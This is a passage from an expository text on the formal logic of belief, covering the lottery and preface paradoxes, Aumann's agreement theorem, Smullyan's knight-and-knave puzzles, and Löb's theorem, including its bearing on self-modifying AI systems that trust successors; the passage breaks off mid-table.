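In the third row, Nora's credence is 0.366 in no errors and 0.370 in exactly one, which leaves 0.264 for two or more. In the last row there are so many possibilities, each so improbable, that she can exclude only the least probable one. Her beliefs are closed and consistent within each row, but not if we combine the rows. She can therefore believe each claim when she considers it separately, and believe the preface when she considers the whole book, but she cannot believe all the claims and the preface together in answer to one question.

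Even an irrelevant detail can change which sets are stable. Suppose that Ingrid also wonders whether a fair coin on the table landed heads. Each of her worlds splits into two equal halves, so the probabilities are now 0.3, 0.3, 0.125, 0.125, 0.05, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.025. The two halves of s1 have 0.3 each, but the other worlds add up to 0.4, so s1 is no longer stable. The first four worlds fail too, because two of them have only 0.125 each and the worlds outside add up to 0.15. The first six fail because two of them have 0.05 each, which only equals the total outside. Only the whole set is stable, so Ingrid no longer has a view on the swan once she considers the coin.

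That is a bad result, and a defender of Leitgeb's theory has to say that the coin does not belong in the model if Ingrid is asking about the bird. Other theories have this problem too. Lin and Kelly (2012) prove a series of theorems in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic* showing that rules for turning credences into beliefs become trivial if they have to ignore the question being asked.

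A different objection applies to any rule based only on credences. Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, lists merely statistical evidence alongside the two paradoxes as a challenge to the thesis. Suppose that a bus hit your parked car at night. In one case, your only evidence is that the blue company runs 90% of the buses in town. In the other, two companies run equal numbers of buses, but a witness who is right 90% of the time says that the bus was blue. Your credence that it was blue is 0.9 in both cases. Lara Buchak argues that only the witness's testimony can justify full belief, just as courts do not convict on statistics alone. The stability test can't distinguish the two cases, because the credences are the same. If Buchak is right, adjusting the thresholds or questions will not produce the correct rule.

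### Strong belief and best guesses

Some of the disagreement may be about which state of mind counts as belief. In Stalnaker's logic of knowledge and belief, believing p is very demanding, because it includes believing that one knows p:

**Bp → BKp**

This axiom also corrects an oddity in the earlier combination of KD45 with S5, where Mira was convinced both that it was raining and that she didn't know it. Stalnaker rejects the principle that caused this, negative introspection for knowledge, and adds that anyone who believes something also believes that she knows it.

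Stalnaker's axioms imply that an agent believes p exactly when, for all she knows, she knows p. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* proves this in two parts. If she believes p, then she believes that she knows it. Since her beliefs are consistent and include whatever she knows, she can't also know that she doesn't know p. Conversely, if she doesn't believe p, then by another axiom she knows that she doesn't. Since knowing p would require believing it, she also knows that she doesn't know p.

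For belief alone, this system has exactly the theorems of KD45, so strong belief is closed under conjunction. But if we keep only the definition of belief as "for all she knows, she knows it", closure depends on positive introspection for knowledge, which Williamson attacks with his margin-for-error argument. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* gives a four-world model without that principle in which an agent believes p and believes q but does not believe their conjunction.

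The lottery is easy to handle if belief is strong belief. Before the draw, Lena doesn't take herself to know that her ticket will lose, so she doesn't strongly believe it. The preface is more difficult, because authors often do take themselves to know each thing they have written. If Nora does, she strongly believes all her claims, and closure prevents her from also believing that one of them is false. In Stalnaker's logic, the preface must therefore be either a mistake or an expression of something weaker than belief.

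At the other extreme, John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in 2016 that ordinary belief is weak. Their argument, as Weatherson presents it, starts with a television panellist who says, "I think Tranmere will win the Champions League." The remark seems sincere and reasonable if she merely considers Tranmere the most likely winner. With 20 equally matched rivals, her credence might be about 5%. If "think" means "believe", she can believe something she considers very improbable.

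Weatherson replies that this is a separate topic. He uses "belief" to mean the mental side of knowledge, and he argues that planning depends on it. Something is wrong if somebody intends to catch a flight, believes that the bus is the only way to the airport, and does not intend to take the bus. If the bus is only her best guess, she may reasonably keep other options open.

Recent accounts of weak belief treat what an agent believes as relative to a question. In *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief*, Jovićević (2025) gives the example of a marble drawn at random from an urn of 100, of which 45 are blue, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow. If you are asked what colour the marble is, you can reasonably say you think it's blue. If you are asked whether it is blue or not, you should say you think it isn't, since the probability that it isn't blue is 0.55.

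In Jovićević's model, you believe the most specific answer that is more than *t* times as probable as each equally specific rival. A cautious person has a high *t*. "Blue or green" is less specific than "blue", and its rivals are other pairs of colours. The model excludes pairs that skip a colour of intermediate probability, such as "blue or red" when green's probability lies between theirs.

| Value of *t* | What colour is it? | Is it blue or not? |
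| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | blue | not blue |
| 1.6 | blue or green | no view |
| 2 | no view | no view |

In the middle row, "blue" fails because 0.45 is less than 1.6 times 0.30, but "blue or green" passes because 0.75 is more than 1.6 times the 0.45 for "green or red".

Stability theory's answer to the first question is similar to the middle row's. It allows "blue or green" but never "blue", because a stable belief always has a credence above one half. On the second question it allows "not blue". Each of these beliefs is more likely true than false, but together they imply that the marble is green, which has a probability of 0.30.

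## Two observers with the same starting point: when rational agents can disagree

A friend puts four cups in a row and hides a coin under one of them, chosen at random. Vera and Emil want to know whether it is under an end cup (cup 1 or cup 4). Before either looks, both have a credence of 1/2 that it is. Then Vera sees which half of the row the coin is in, and Emil peeks under cup 4 and finds nothing. Each knows what the other checked, but not what the other found. The coin is under cup 1.

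Vera now considers only cups 1 and 2 possible, and one of those is an end cup, so her credence in an end cup is still 1/2. Emil considers cups 1, 2 and 3 possible, and only one of those is an end cup, so his credence has dropped to 1/3. They disagree because they have seen different things, and neither has made a mistake.

### Aumann's theorem

The economist Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that under certain conditions such a disagreement cannot last. He makes three main assumptions:

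- **A shared prior.** The two people had the same credences before they received any private evidence. Each then updates by conditioning, which means dropping the worlds that her evidence rules out and scaling up the rest in proportion.
- **Partitions.** The evidence a person might receive divides the worlds into cells that do not overlap, and she learns which cell contains the actual world. Vera's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Emil's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. This is knowledge as S5 describes it, so nobody ever rules out the actual world.
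- **Common knowledge.** Both credences are common knowledge, the counterpart of common belief with "knows" in place of "believes".

If all three hold, the two credences are equal, however different the evidence behind them. Aumann called the result mathematically trivial once the framework is in place, and the proof is short:

1. Let C be the set of worlds that we can reach from the actual world by a chain of either person's arrows. As with common belief, whatever is common knowledge is true throughout C. Since a person's arrows join all the worlds in a cell, C consists of whole cells of Vera's and also of whole cells of Emil's.
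2. Suppose it is common knowledge that Vera's credence in p is *q*. Then in each of her cells inside C, the p-worlds have a share *q* of the cell's probability.
3. If p has the same share of every cell, it has that share of C as a whole.
4. By the same reasoning, if it is common knowledge that Emil's credence in p is *r*, then p has a share *r* of C. The prior is the same, so *q* = *r*.

In the cups example, C contains all four worlds, because Vera's arrows join 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, and Emil's join 2 to 3. Vera's credence is common knowledge because it is 1/2 in both of her cells. Emil's credence is not common knowledge, because it is 1/3 in one cell and 1 in the other, so the theorem does not yet apply.

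Aumann used this model, without the cups, to show that two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. Vera knows that Emil's credence is 1/3, because it would be 1/3 whether the coin was under cup 1 or cup 2. Emil knows that hers is 1/2. But he leaves open that the coin is under cup 3. If it were, Vera would leave open that it was under cup 4, and so that his credence was 1. He therefore doesn't know that she knows his credence.

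### Saying the numbers aloud

Vera and Emil can reach common knowledge by taking turns to announce their credences. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange ends in agreement after finitely many steps. Here it takes four announcements:

| Announcement | What it rules out | Vera then leaves open | Emil then leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
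| Vera: 1/2 | Nothing. She would say this wherever the coin was. | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Emil: 1/3 | Cup 4, because he would have said 1. | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Vera: 1/2 | Cup 3, because she would now have said 0. | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Emil: 1/2 | Nothing. | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

Emil's first announcement tells neither of them anything new about the coin, since both had already ruled out cup 4. But it makes it common knowledge that cup 4 is empty. If the coin were under cup 3, Vera could now work that out and would say 0. When she says 1/2 again, Emil learns that the coin is not there and changes his estimate, which he did not do the first time she said 1/2.

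Reaching agreement can take much longer. For any number *n*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case where both people repeat the same conflicting credences for *n* − 1 steps and agree at step *n*.

Two people can also agree on a credence without sharing their evidence. Suppose Vera and Emil each see a different one of two fair coins and are asked whether the coins match. Each says 1/2 whichever side they see, so their answers reveal nothing about the coins, although together they have enough information to settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such cases are rare, in that they depend on exact coincidences in the prior. If each coin had a 51% chance of landing heads, a person who saw heads would say 0.51 and a person who saw tails would say 0.49, so the first announcement would reveal how that person's coin landed.

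Reaching agreement can take people further from the truth. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, a survey that shares Aumann's title, Bonanno and Nehring (1997) describe two scientists who both start with a credence of 75% in a false hypothesis. After their experiments, one is at 86% and the other at 71%. They exchange credences until both are at 78%, which is further from the truth than the 75% they started with.

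### Bets and arrests

Suppose that before they talk, Vera and Emil consider trading a ticket that pays $1 if the coin is under an end cup. The ticket is worth 50 cents to her and 33 cents to him, so he offers to sell her one for 40 cents. His offer rules out cup 4, because he would not sell a ticket he knew was worth a dollar. Her acceptance then rules out cup 3, because she would not buy a ticket she knew was worthless. Once she accepts, the ticket is worth 50 cents to him too, and he no longer wants to sell. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general result of this kind in 1982. If traders with a shared prior have already agreed on an efficient allocation of goods, new private information cannot lead to a trade that they commonly know they all want.

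In the 1980s Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach extended Aumann's theorem from credences to decisions. In Bacharach's story, two detectives from the same police school investigate a murder separately, then meet and tell each other only whom they plan to arrest. If their plans become common knowledge, they arrest the same person. The proof assumes the Sure-Thing Principle. Under this principle, if you would arrest the butler whatever the blood type of a stain, you should arrest him without testing the stain. A version of the principle holds automatically for credences, as step 3 of Aumann's proof shows.

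Two agents with the same starting point can make different decisions even when those decisions are common knowledge. Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum imagine detectives who follow a simple rule when there are three suspects, A, B and C. A detective who has cleared exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and a detective who has cleared nobody arrests nobody. Columbo has cleared C, so he plans to arrest A. Maigret has no clues, so he plans no arrest. When their plans are common knowledge, Maigret can infer that Columbo has cleared either B or C, but not which, so he still plans no arrest.

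Columbo would arrest A in either case, so the Sure-Thing Principle seems to require Maigret to do the same. Moses and Nachum reply that Columbo could never be in Maigret's position, because he would have to have cleared B or C without knowing which, and an introspective detective always knows whom he has cleared.

### When one of them may be mistaken

The theorem is about knowledge, which is always true. To see what happens with belief, take three cups, with the coin again under cup 1. Vera sees nothing. Emil glances at the table and becomes certain that cup 3 is empty, but he would have been just as certain if the coin had been there:

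| Coin under | Vera's belief worlds | Emil's belief worlds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (actual) | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |

Vera and Emil are both ideal KD45 believers. If all three cups were equally likely at the start, Vera's credence that the coin is under cup 1 is 1/3 and Emil's is 1/2. These credences are the same in every row, so they are common belief, and talking will not change them.

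The model comes from Collins's *How We Can Agree to Disagree*. Aumann's proof fails at its first step because the set C contains all three worlds, but Emil's belief worlds do not include world 3, so his credence is calculated over only part of C. Collins calls world 3 a blindspot for Emil, a world he rules out even when it is actual. Collins proves that the agreement theorem holds for belief if the shared prior gives probability zero to both people's blindspots, but he thinks this condition makes the theorem useless. Emil has some reason to give his own blindspot probability zero, since he cannot coherently believe that he is wrong about the cup. Vera has no such reason, and once she allows that he may be wrong, they do not share a prior.

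The coin is under cup 1, so Emil is right. They disagree because Vera considers it possible that he is wrong. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, shows that this is part of a general pattern. Aumann's proof assumes common knowledge of which prior people share, and common knowledge that they learn only truths, have positive introspection, and update by conditioning. Lederman weakens these assumptions one at a time and finds disagreements in each case, even though the two people share a prior and meet the other conditions in the actual world.

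Negative introspection matters less. Dov Samet proved in 1990 that people with a shared prior cannot agree to disagree even if they lack it, as long as they have positive introspection and whatever they know is true. The theorem therefore holds even when their information does not partition the worlds.

An economist might object that Emil should have conditioned on "It seems to me that cup 3 is empty", which is true, instead of "Cup 3 is empty", which might not be. The cup would have seemed empty to him wherever the coin was, so he has learned nothing, and his credence should be 1/3 like Vera's. Collins answers that it is very hard to infer facts about cups and coins from how things seem, as philosophers found when they tried to base all knowledge on appearances. I think the objection succeeds for Emil, because we have described his glance completely. It is less useful for real people, who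 rarely have a prior over all the ways their senses could mislead them.

### Agreement results for KD45 belief

Collins's result needs a prior that ignores everyone's possible mistakes. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, avoid stating such a condition by defining a shared prior differently. Their believers always know their own credences, so we can group the worlds by what a person's credences are in each, even if her belief worlds do not form a partition. A prior is shared if we get each person's credences by conditioning it on the fact that she has them. (This places no condition on credences that the prior gives no chance of arising.)

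By this definition, Vera and Emil have no shared prior in the game with three cups. Emil's credences are the same in every world, so conditioning on them rules out no worlds. A shared prior would have to give cup 3 a probability of 0 to produce Emil's credences and 1/3 to produce Vera's.

Bonanno and Nehring prove that two KD45 believers have a shared prior in this sense if and only if they do not agree to disagree about any aspect of their beliefs. These aspects include credences and expected values, such as what a ticket is worth. Aumann's theorem covers only one direction, from a shared prior to agreement.

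The definition allows a shared prior that rules out the actual world. One of Bonanno and Nehring's examples, about a man whose acquaintance misspells his name, has the same structure as Sally and Anne's marble. Sally thinks that she and Anne agree, so their disagreement is not common belief. A prior that gives probability 1 to the marble being in the basket counts as shared, although the marble is in the box. Bonanno and Nehring therefore also define a stronger version, in which the prior must give the actual world a positive probability. Two people meet this condition only if neither has any false beliefs and it is common belief that neither has any.

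In *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree*, Hellman (2012) studies decisions, credences and conversations among KD45 believers. He concludes, however, that under fairly broad conditions they cannot agree to disagree, even if their beliefs can be false. Together with Collins's example, this means that false beliefs allow agents to agree to disagree but do not guarantee that they will.

### Must rational people share a prior?

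Aumann took his defence of shared priors from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people's credences should differ only because they have had different information. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. But he did not think this evidence conclusive, because people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic biases.

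In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) argues, against Aumann, that if shared priors make public disagreement impossible, a theory that assumes them will fail to explain important features of the world, since apparently rational people publicly disagree all the time. Morris also asks why economists let preferences vary from person to person but require everyone to start with the same probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both from a person's choices.

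Lederman's examples weaken the first argument, because rational people who share a prior can disagree publicly if it is not common knowledge that they share it. The examples do not affect the second argument. Harsanyi's principle is plausible when a friend has chosen between cups at random, but it is less clear which credences everyone should start with about a new scientific theory.

Gul (1998) makes a more radical objection in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*. He distinguishes two interpretations of the model. On the first, the worlds are only a device for describing what people now believe about each other, so there was never a time before they had their evidence, and a prior from that time is meaningless. On the second, there was such a time and the prior is meaningful, but Gul calls this interpretation distinctively non-Bayesian and finds the assumption that everyone had the same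 prior problematic.

Bonanno and Nehring's theorem is a reply to the complaint about meaning, because agreement is a property of people's present beliefs. They illustrate it with an example from Gul. Vera can see whether it is raining. Emil can't, and his credence in rain is either 0.4 or 0.5. Vera considers these equally likely, whatever the weather, and all of this is common belief. There is no claim on which they agree to disagree in Aumann's sense, except that they have no shared prior either. To find the hidden disagreement, consider a ticket with these payments:

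| | Emil's credence in rain is 0.4 | Emil's credence in rain is 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | $0 | $22 |
| No rain | $20 | $2 |

Vera expects the ticket to pay $11 whether or not it is raining, because the two amounts in each row average $11. Emil expects it to pay $12 in either column. So it is common belief that each expects to gain if Vera sells Emil the ticket for $11.50.

This explains, without referring to the past, what it means to share a prior, but it does not show that rational people must share one. A dealer could buy the ticket from Vera for $11.40 and sell it to Emil for $11.60, making a guaranteed profit. One person who valued the ticket at both $11 and $12 would be irrational, but Vera and Emil are two people, and neither is certain to lose.

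Another argument for shared priors concerns their origins. Hanson (2006) shows that, under certain assumptions, Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. Suppose Emil is more optimistic than Vera about every new business, and both believe he inherited this from his parents for reasons unrelated to which businesses succeed. He would then struggle to explain why his optimism should be a better guide than her caution. He can keep his optimism if he thinks his prior has a better origin than hers, but then they disagree about that too.

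### Where a disagreement comes from

Vera and Emil disagreed over the four cups because they had different evidence, and they could have ended the disagreement at once by saying what they had seen. Exchanging credences also worked but took longer. Credences carry less information, as an example from Aumann shows. If someone starts with no idea how biased a coin is, her credence that the next toss will be heads is 2/3 after a single toss that lands heads, and also after three heads and a tail, so anyone who hears only "2/3" doesn't know how much evidence she has.

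Two people with different priors can share all their evidence and still disagree. Different plausibility orders have the same effect on full belief, as they did for Ingrid and Otto. More evidence may bring them closer, though. Suppose Vera treats every bias of a coin as equally likely, and Emil reasons as if he had already seen eight heads in a row. Vera's credence that the next toss will be heads is 0.5, and Emil's is 0.9. After they both watch 1,000 tosses, 500 of them heads, Vera's credence is still 0.5 and Emil's is about 0.504.

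People can also disagree because they have done different amounts of thinking. Ruth may think that 2021 is probably prime while her friend, who has the same prior and the same evidence, has found its factors. He can change her mind by showing her the multiplication. Aumann's theorem leaves out such cases because it assumes that everyone calculates perfectly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Lederman quotes, concluded in 2005 that computational complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, and that this directs attention back to differences in priors.

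Even when people reason well enough, they may doubt that others do. In the experiment reported in *Diverging Opinions* (2012), subjects kept disagreeing after they had received enough information to agree. They underused information they had to infer from other people's actions, but not information they received directly, which suggests that they were too sceptical of other people's decisions. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2007), Hanson and Cowen attribute typical disagreements partly to random influences on belief and partly to priors by which each person considers himself a better reasoner than others. They add that people seem to disapprove of such priors when criticising others.

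## “You will never believe that I am truthful”: believers and self-referential sentences

Felix visits an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. Felix believes this. A native tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight."

If the native is a knight, his statement is true, so Felix will never believe that he is one. If he is a knave, his statement is false, so Felix will believe it. Let k stand for "The native is a knight", and let Bk mean that Felix believes k, now or later. The rules and the native's statement together give us:

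**k ↔ ¬Bk**

In words, the native is a knight exactly when Felix never believes that the native is a knight. The logician Raymond Smullyan built his puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987) around statements like this. In Moore's paradox, "It is raining and I do not believe it" combines a fact about the weather with a claim about belief, whereas the truth of the native's statement depends only on what Felix will believe about the native.

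### A visitor who is sure of his own consistency

Suppose that Felix has closure and positive introspection, and believes that he has them. Smullyan calls such a person a reasoner of type 4, and someone with only closure a reasoner of type 1. Suppose Felix also believes that he is and will remain consistent. He can then reason as follows:

1. "Suppose I come to believe k. I already believe that k implies ¬Bk, so I will believe ¬Bk." (Closure)
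2. "I will also believe Bk." (Positive introspection)
3. "So if I ever believe k, I will be inconsistent."
4. "But I am consistent, so I will never believe k."
5. "That is what the native said, so he is a knight."

At line 5, Felix comes to believe k. By positive introspection he also believes Bk, but at line 4 he concluded ¬Bk. His beliefs are therefore inconsistent, and by closure he believes everything. He could have avoided this if he had not been sure of his own consistency.

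Every KD45 agent is sure of her own consistency. But she also has to be consistent, so she can never believe the equivalence in the first place. We can check this with belief worlds:

1. Suppose that k ↔ ¬Bk is true in all her belief worlds. By the KD45 conditions on the accessibility relation, she has the same belief worlds at each of them as she has at the actual world. So Bk is true in all of them or in none.
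2. If Bk is true in all of them, then k is false in all of them. She has at least one belief world, so Bk is false there after all.
3. If Bk is true in none of them, then k is true in all of them, which makes Bk true there after all.

A slightly longer argument gives the same result without negative introspection.

The equivalence can still be true. If the native is a knight and Felix leaves the question open, then k and ¬Bk both hold. Felix can therefore hear true and well-supported information that he cannot consistently accept, which makes the native's statement another exception to the Success postulate. Smullyan advises giving up the belief that the rules of the island hold.

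### Visitors with more or less confidence

Felix could instead keep believing the rules and stop believing that he is consistent. If he is in fact consistent, he will never believe k, because lines 1 to 3 are correct. Suppose he is also what *Forever Undecided* calls stable, meaning that whenever he believes that he believes something, he does believe it. Then he will never believe that the native is a knave either. If he did, he would believe Bk, which is equivalent to "the native is a knave", and by stability he would believe k as well. He remains undecided forever, although a bystander who knows that Felix is consistent can work out that the native is a knight.

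A visitor who believes that he is infallible, whom Smullyan calls conceited, needs much less introspection to end up with a false belief about his own beliefs. Suppose he has only closure, but is sure that if he believes the native is a knight, then the native is one. He reasons that if the native were a knave, he would come to believe that the native was a knight, and so the native would be a knight. He concludes that the native is a knight, and therefore that he does not believe the native is a knight.

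| Visitor (all believe the rules) | What he ends up believing | If the rules hold, the native is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1, and sure that he is infallible | "He is a knight and I don't believe that he is" | a knave |
| Type 4, and sure that he is consistent | everything | a knave |
| Type 4, and in fact consistent and stable | no view on the native | a knight |

Smullyan uses the island to explain two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If we read B as "is provable in this system", a system of arithmetic has the abilities of a type 4 reasoner. Gödel found a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and the system can prove this equivalence. Felix can stop believing the rules of the island, but the equivalence remains a theorem of the system. So if the system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and the undecided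 visitor illustrates the first.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives us no reason to doubt arithmetic. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent, so a proof within arithmetic of its own consistency would not have been a reason to trust it. Smullyan compares relying on such a proof to trusting a man because he says he is always truthful.

### The Burge-Buridan paradox

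Felix can avoid trouble by doubting a stranger. He has no stranger to doubt if he considers this sentence:

> I do not believe that this sentence is true.

The philosopher Tyler Burge discussed sentences of this type in 1978 and credited the paradox to the medieval logician Jean Buridan. If we call the sentence β, then β is true exactly when Felix does not believe that β is true. This has the same form as k ↔ ¬Bk, with "β is true" in place of k. But here the equivalence follows from the meanings of β and "true". An agent who believes every logical truth therefore has to believe the equivalence, but no KD45 agent can believe it.

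Some philosophers respond to the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") by denying that the usual principle about truth applies to the liar sentence. Caie argues that the liar gives us no similar reason to deny it for β, because the equivalence for β is compatible with classical logic. His model has the same arrows as Yamada's two-world model for Moore's sentence:

| World | Is β true? | Felix's only belief world | Does he believe that β is true? |
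| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w1 | yes | w2 | no |
| w2 | no | w1 | yes |

The equivalence holds in both worlds, and Felix's beliefs are consistent and closed, but positive introspection fails at w2, where he believes that β is true and also believes that he doesn't believe it. Caie concludes that ideal agents can be consistent and closed and believe all logical truths, but cannot always have positive introspection as well.

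Dropping positive introspection does remove the conflict in this model, but the model also lacks negative introspection. At w1 Felix does not believe that β is true, yet he believes that he does. The failure is unavoidable, because negative introspection at every world would bring the contradiction back:

1. Suppose that at some world Felix does not believe that β is true. By negative introspection he believes that he doesn't, and by the equivalence he then believes that β is true. This is a contradiction, so he believes that β is true at every world.
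2. He therefore also believes, at every world, that he believes it.
3. But since he believes that β is true, the equivalence makes him believe that he does not believe it. His beliefs are inconsistent.

So anyone who accepts closure, consistency and the equivalence has to restrict both kinds of introspection. Caie mentions that an agent could keep both under a weaker logic for words such as "not" and "or". He adds that weakening the logic would be ad hoc without independent reasons to do so, and that it is controversial whether there are any.

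The paradox counts against KD45 as a norm, because nobody who understands β could comply with KD45. A defender could reasonably require introspection only for ordinary beliefs, such as those about weather or oysters. Shoemaker's argument for positive introspection suggests this restriction. On his method, one finds out what one believes about oysters by considering the oysters. The method fails for β because whether β is true depends on whether one believes it.

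### Löb's theorem

Felix's next problem is his rheumatism. A doctor he trusts says that the island's baths work by suggestion, so if he believes the cure will work, it will. Felix has no evidence that he will ever believe the cure will work. Then a native says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

Let C stand for "The cure will work". Felix believes BC → C because of the doctor. Because of the native, he believes that k is true exactly when Bk → C is true. If he is a type 4 reasoner, he can continue:

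1. "Suppose I come to believe k. Then I will believe what the native said, that Bk → C." (Closure)
2. "I will also believe Bk." (Positive introspection)
3. "So I will believe C." (Closure)
4. "If I believe C, then C is true, as the doctor said. So if I ever believe k, the cure will work."
5. "This is exactly what the native said, so he is a knight."

Felix now believes k, so he also believes Bk. From this and line 4, he concludes that the cure will work, and it will if the doctor was right.

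The mathematician Martin Löb proved the corresponding theorem about provability in 1955. To get the general version for belief, suppose that for every sentence p there is a native who tells Felix, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then p." (In arithmetic, Gödel's method supplies a suitable sentence for every p.) Then:

**B(Bp → p) → Bp**

In words, if Felix believes that he would be right to believe p, then he believes p. The converse is trivial, since anyone who believes p also believes "If I believe p, then p". So he can trust his judgement about p only if he believes p.

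Before she had tried all the possible divisors of 2021, Ruth might have said, "If I ever conclude that 2021 is prime, then it will be." This sounds like ordinary confidence in her arithmetic, but if Löb's theorem applied to her, she would have to believe that 2021 is prime, which it isn't.

KD45 agents believe "If I believe p, then p" for every p, so if Löb's theorem applied to them, they would believe everything. Felix's first encounter is the special case where p is a contradiction. "If I believe a contradiction, then it is true" means "I don't believe any contradictions", and by Löb's theorem, an agent who believes this believes a contradiction.

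Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. On the island, such a sentence corresponds to a native telling Felix, "You will believe that I am a knight." Felix believes that k is equivalent to Bk, and so believes Bk → k. By Löb's theorem, Felix believes k, so the native's statement is true and he is a knight. The statement alone would also allow him to be a knave whom Felix doesn't believe.

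### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem also poses a difficulty for an agent who wants to hand over work to another. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty for AI systems that can modify themselves or build new ones, and called it the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines trust in this setting as being able to prove that a later agent's conclusions will be true.

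Suppose a program that performs an action only after proving it safe is considering building a faster successor with the same axioms and rule. The program cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, and if it could, it would have little use for a successor. It therefore needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe.

Since the successor and the program have the same axioms, the program's system can also prove anything the successor can prove. The guarantee therefore amounts to "If my system proves that this action is safe, then it is safe", for every action. By Löb's theorem, the program can prove this about an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. So it could prove the general guarantee only if it could prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

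The program could approve a successor with weaker axioms if its own axioms were strong enough to prove that the weaker ones lead only to truths. But the successor would face the same problem when it built its own successor, so each generation would need weaker axioms than the one before. Adding an axiom that the original system is reliable creates a stronger system, which can prove that the original is reliable but still can't prove its own reliability.

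The obstacle concerns what the program can prove, so it can arise even when the successor is completely reliable and the program has excellent evidence of this. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Mira, for example, can be confident that her credence in rain is accurate even if that credence is only 10%, so trusting her own judgement about rain doesn't commit her to believing in rain. (The logical inductors in an earlier section come to trust their own reasoning in roughly this way.) This does not show that such agents will build trustworthy successors. Armstrong gave no positive result of that kind, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic ones for agents who maximise expected utility.

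### Belief as an operator or a predicate

In the language of KD45, B is an operator that, like "not", attaches to a sentence to make a longer one, so no sentence can contain itself. We can use a basic sentence k for "The native is a knight", but nothing in the logic makes k equivalent to ¬Bk, so the paradoxes cannot arise from the logic alone.

The alternative is to make belief a predicate that applies to names of sentences, as in "Felix believes the sentence '2021 is prime'". We can then say things like "Everything Felix believes about the island is true", which the operator language cannot express. But if the language also includes arithmetic, we can use Gödel's method to number the sentences and construct one that is equivalent to a statement about itself. Felix's first argument then shows that a belief predicate cannot obey all the rules of KD45.

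The problem is even worse for knowledge. In *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, Gorbow (2025) states two such results, one by David Kaplan and Richard Montague (1960) and one by Montague (1963). The later result needs only two assumptions about a knowledge predicate K: whatever is known is true, and whatever the system can prove is known. Let λ be a sentence that is provably equivalent to "λ is not known".

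1. Suppose that λ is known. Then λ is true, so λ is not known. This is a contradiction, so λ is not known.
2. We have now proved "λ is not known". Since λ is equivalent to this, we have also proved λ.
3. Whatever we can prove is known, so λ is known. This contradicts line 1.

The argument uses no introspection of either kind. It also has an island version, in which the native says, "You will never know that I am a knight." Smullyan shows that if the rules hold, no native could say this to a visitor who has closure and believes the rules, even if "know" means only "correctly believe".

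*Languages with Self Reference II* (1988) argues that the apparent advantages of operators, which Montague's result seems to favour, disappear once the language has the means for self-reference. The Burge-Buridan paradox supports this, because Caie treats belief as an operator throughout and the paradox still arises when he adds a truth predicate and a name for one sentence. KD45 therefore avoids such paradoxes because its language has limited expressive power, and the choice of an operator is only part of that limitation.

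### Do the standard logics fail?

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that KD45, S5 and S4 all "crash", meaning that they imply Löb's theorem for an operator whose accessibility relation is serial or reflexive, which leads to a contradiction. His proof of the theorem needs axiom K, necessitation and positive introspection, which the standard logics have, and a self-referential sentence like the native's remark about the cure.

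They do not have the fourth, and without it Löb's theorem does not follow. The theorem fails in a model with a single world that has an arrow to itself and where p is false. The agent does not believe p, so "If I believe p, then p" is true, and she believes it. She therefore trusts her judgement about p without believing p. The model satisfies every condition of KD45 and S5, so neither logic implies Löb's theorem, and each is sound in its own language.

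Ahrenbach expects this reply. He says that people can reason about self-referential sentences and that advanced artificial agents will be able to as well, so a logic that excludes these sentences is unsuitable for either. He adds that many of these logics already include self-reference in their definition of common knowledge, by which p is common knowledge when p is true and everyone knows that p is common knowledge.

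The second point is mistaken. We can define common belief by following chains of arrows, without mentioning common belief itself, and the circular equivalence then follows. Caie reports that KD45 with common belief added is sound and complete. The native's sentence is different because of the word "not". In the one-world model, the agent believes k exactly when k is true, but the native's equivalence makes k true exactly when she doesn't believe it. So in some models no assignment of truth values satisfies the native's equivalence, while the definition of common belief works in every model.

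Ahrenbach's first point is stronger. Felix can understand the sentence β, but KD45 cannot describe an agent who understands β and accepts what it means. This is a reason not to treat KD45 as a complete theory of ideal belief, but we can still use it for Mira's train or Sally's marble, since nobody in those models considers a sentence about its own truth.

### Weaker axioms

Ahrenbach's solution is to give up introspection. In his two "Löb-safe" logics, belief is closed and consistent, knowledge is closed and true, and whatever an agent knows she also believes. Neither belief nor knowledge has positive or negative introspection. To connect the two, he adds one of these axioms:

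| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
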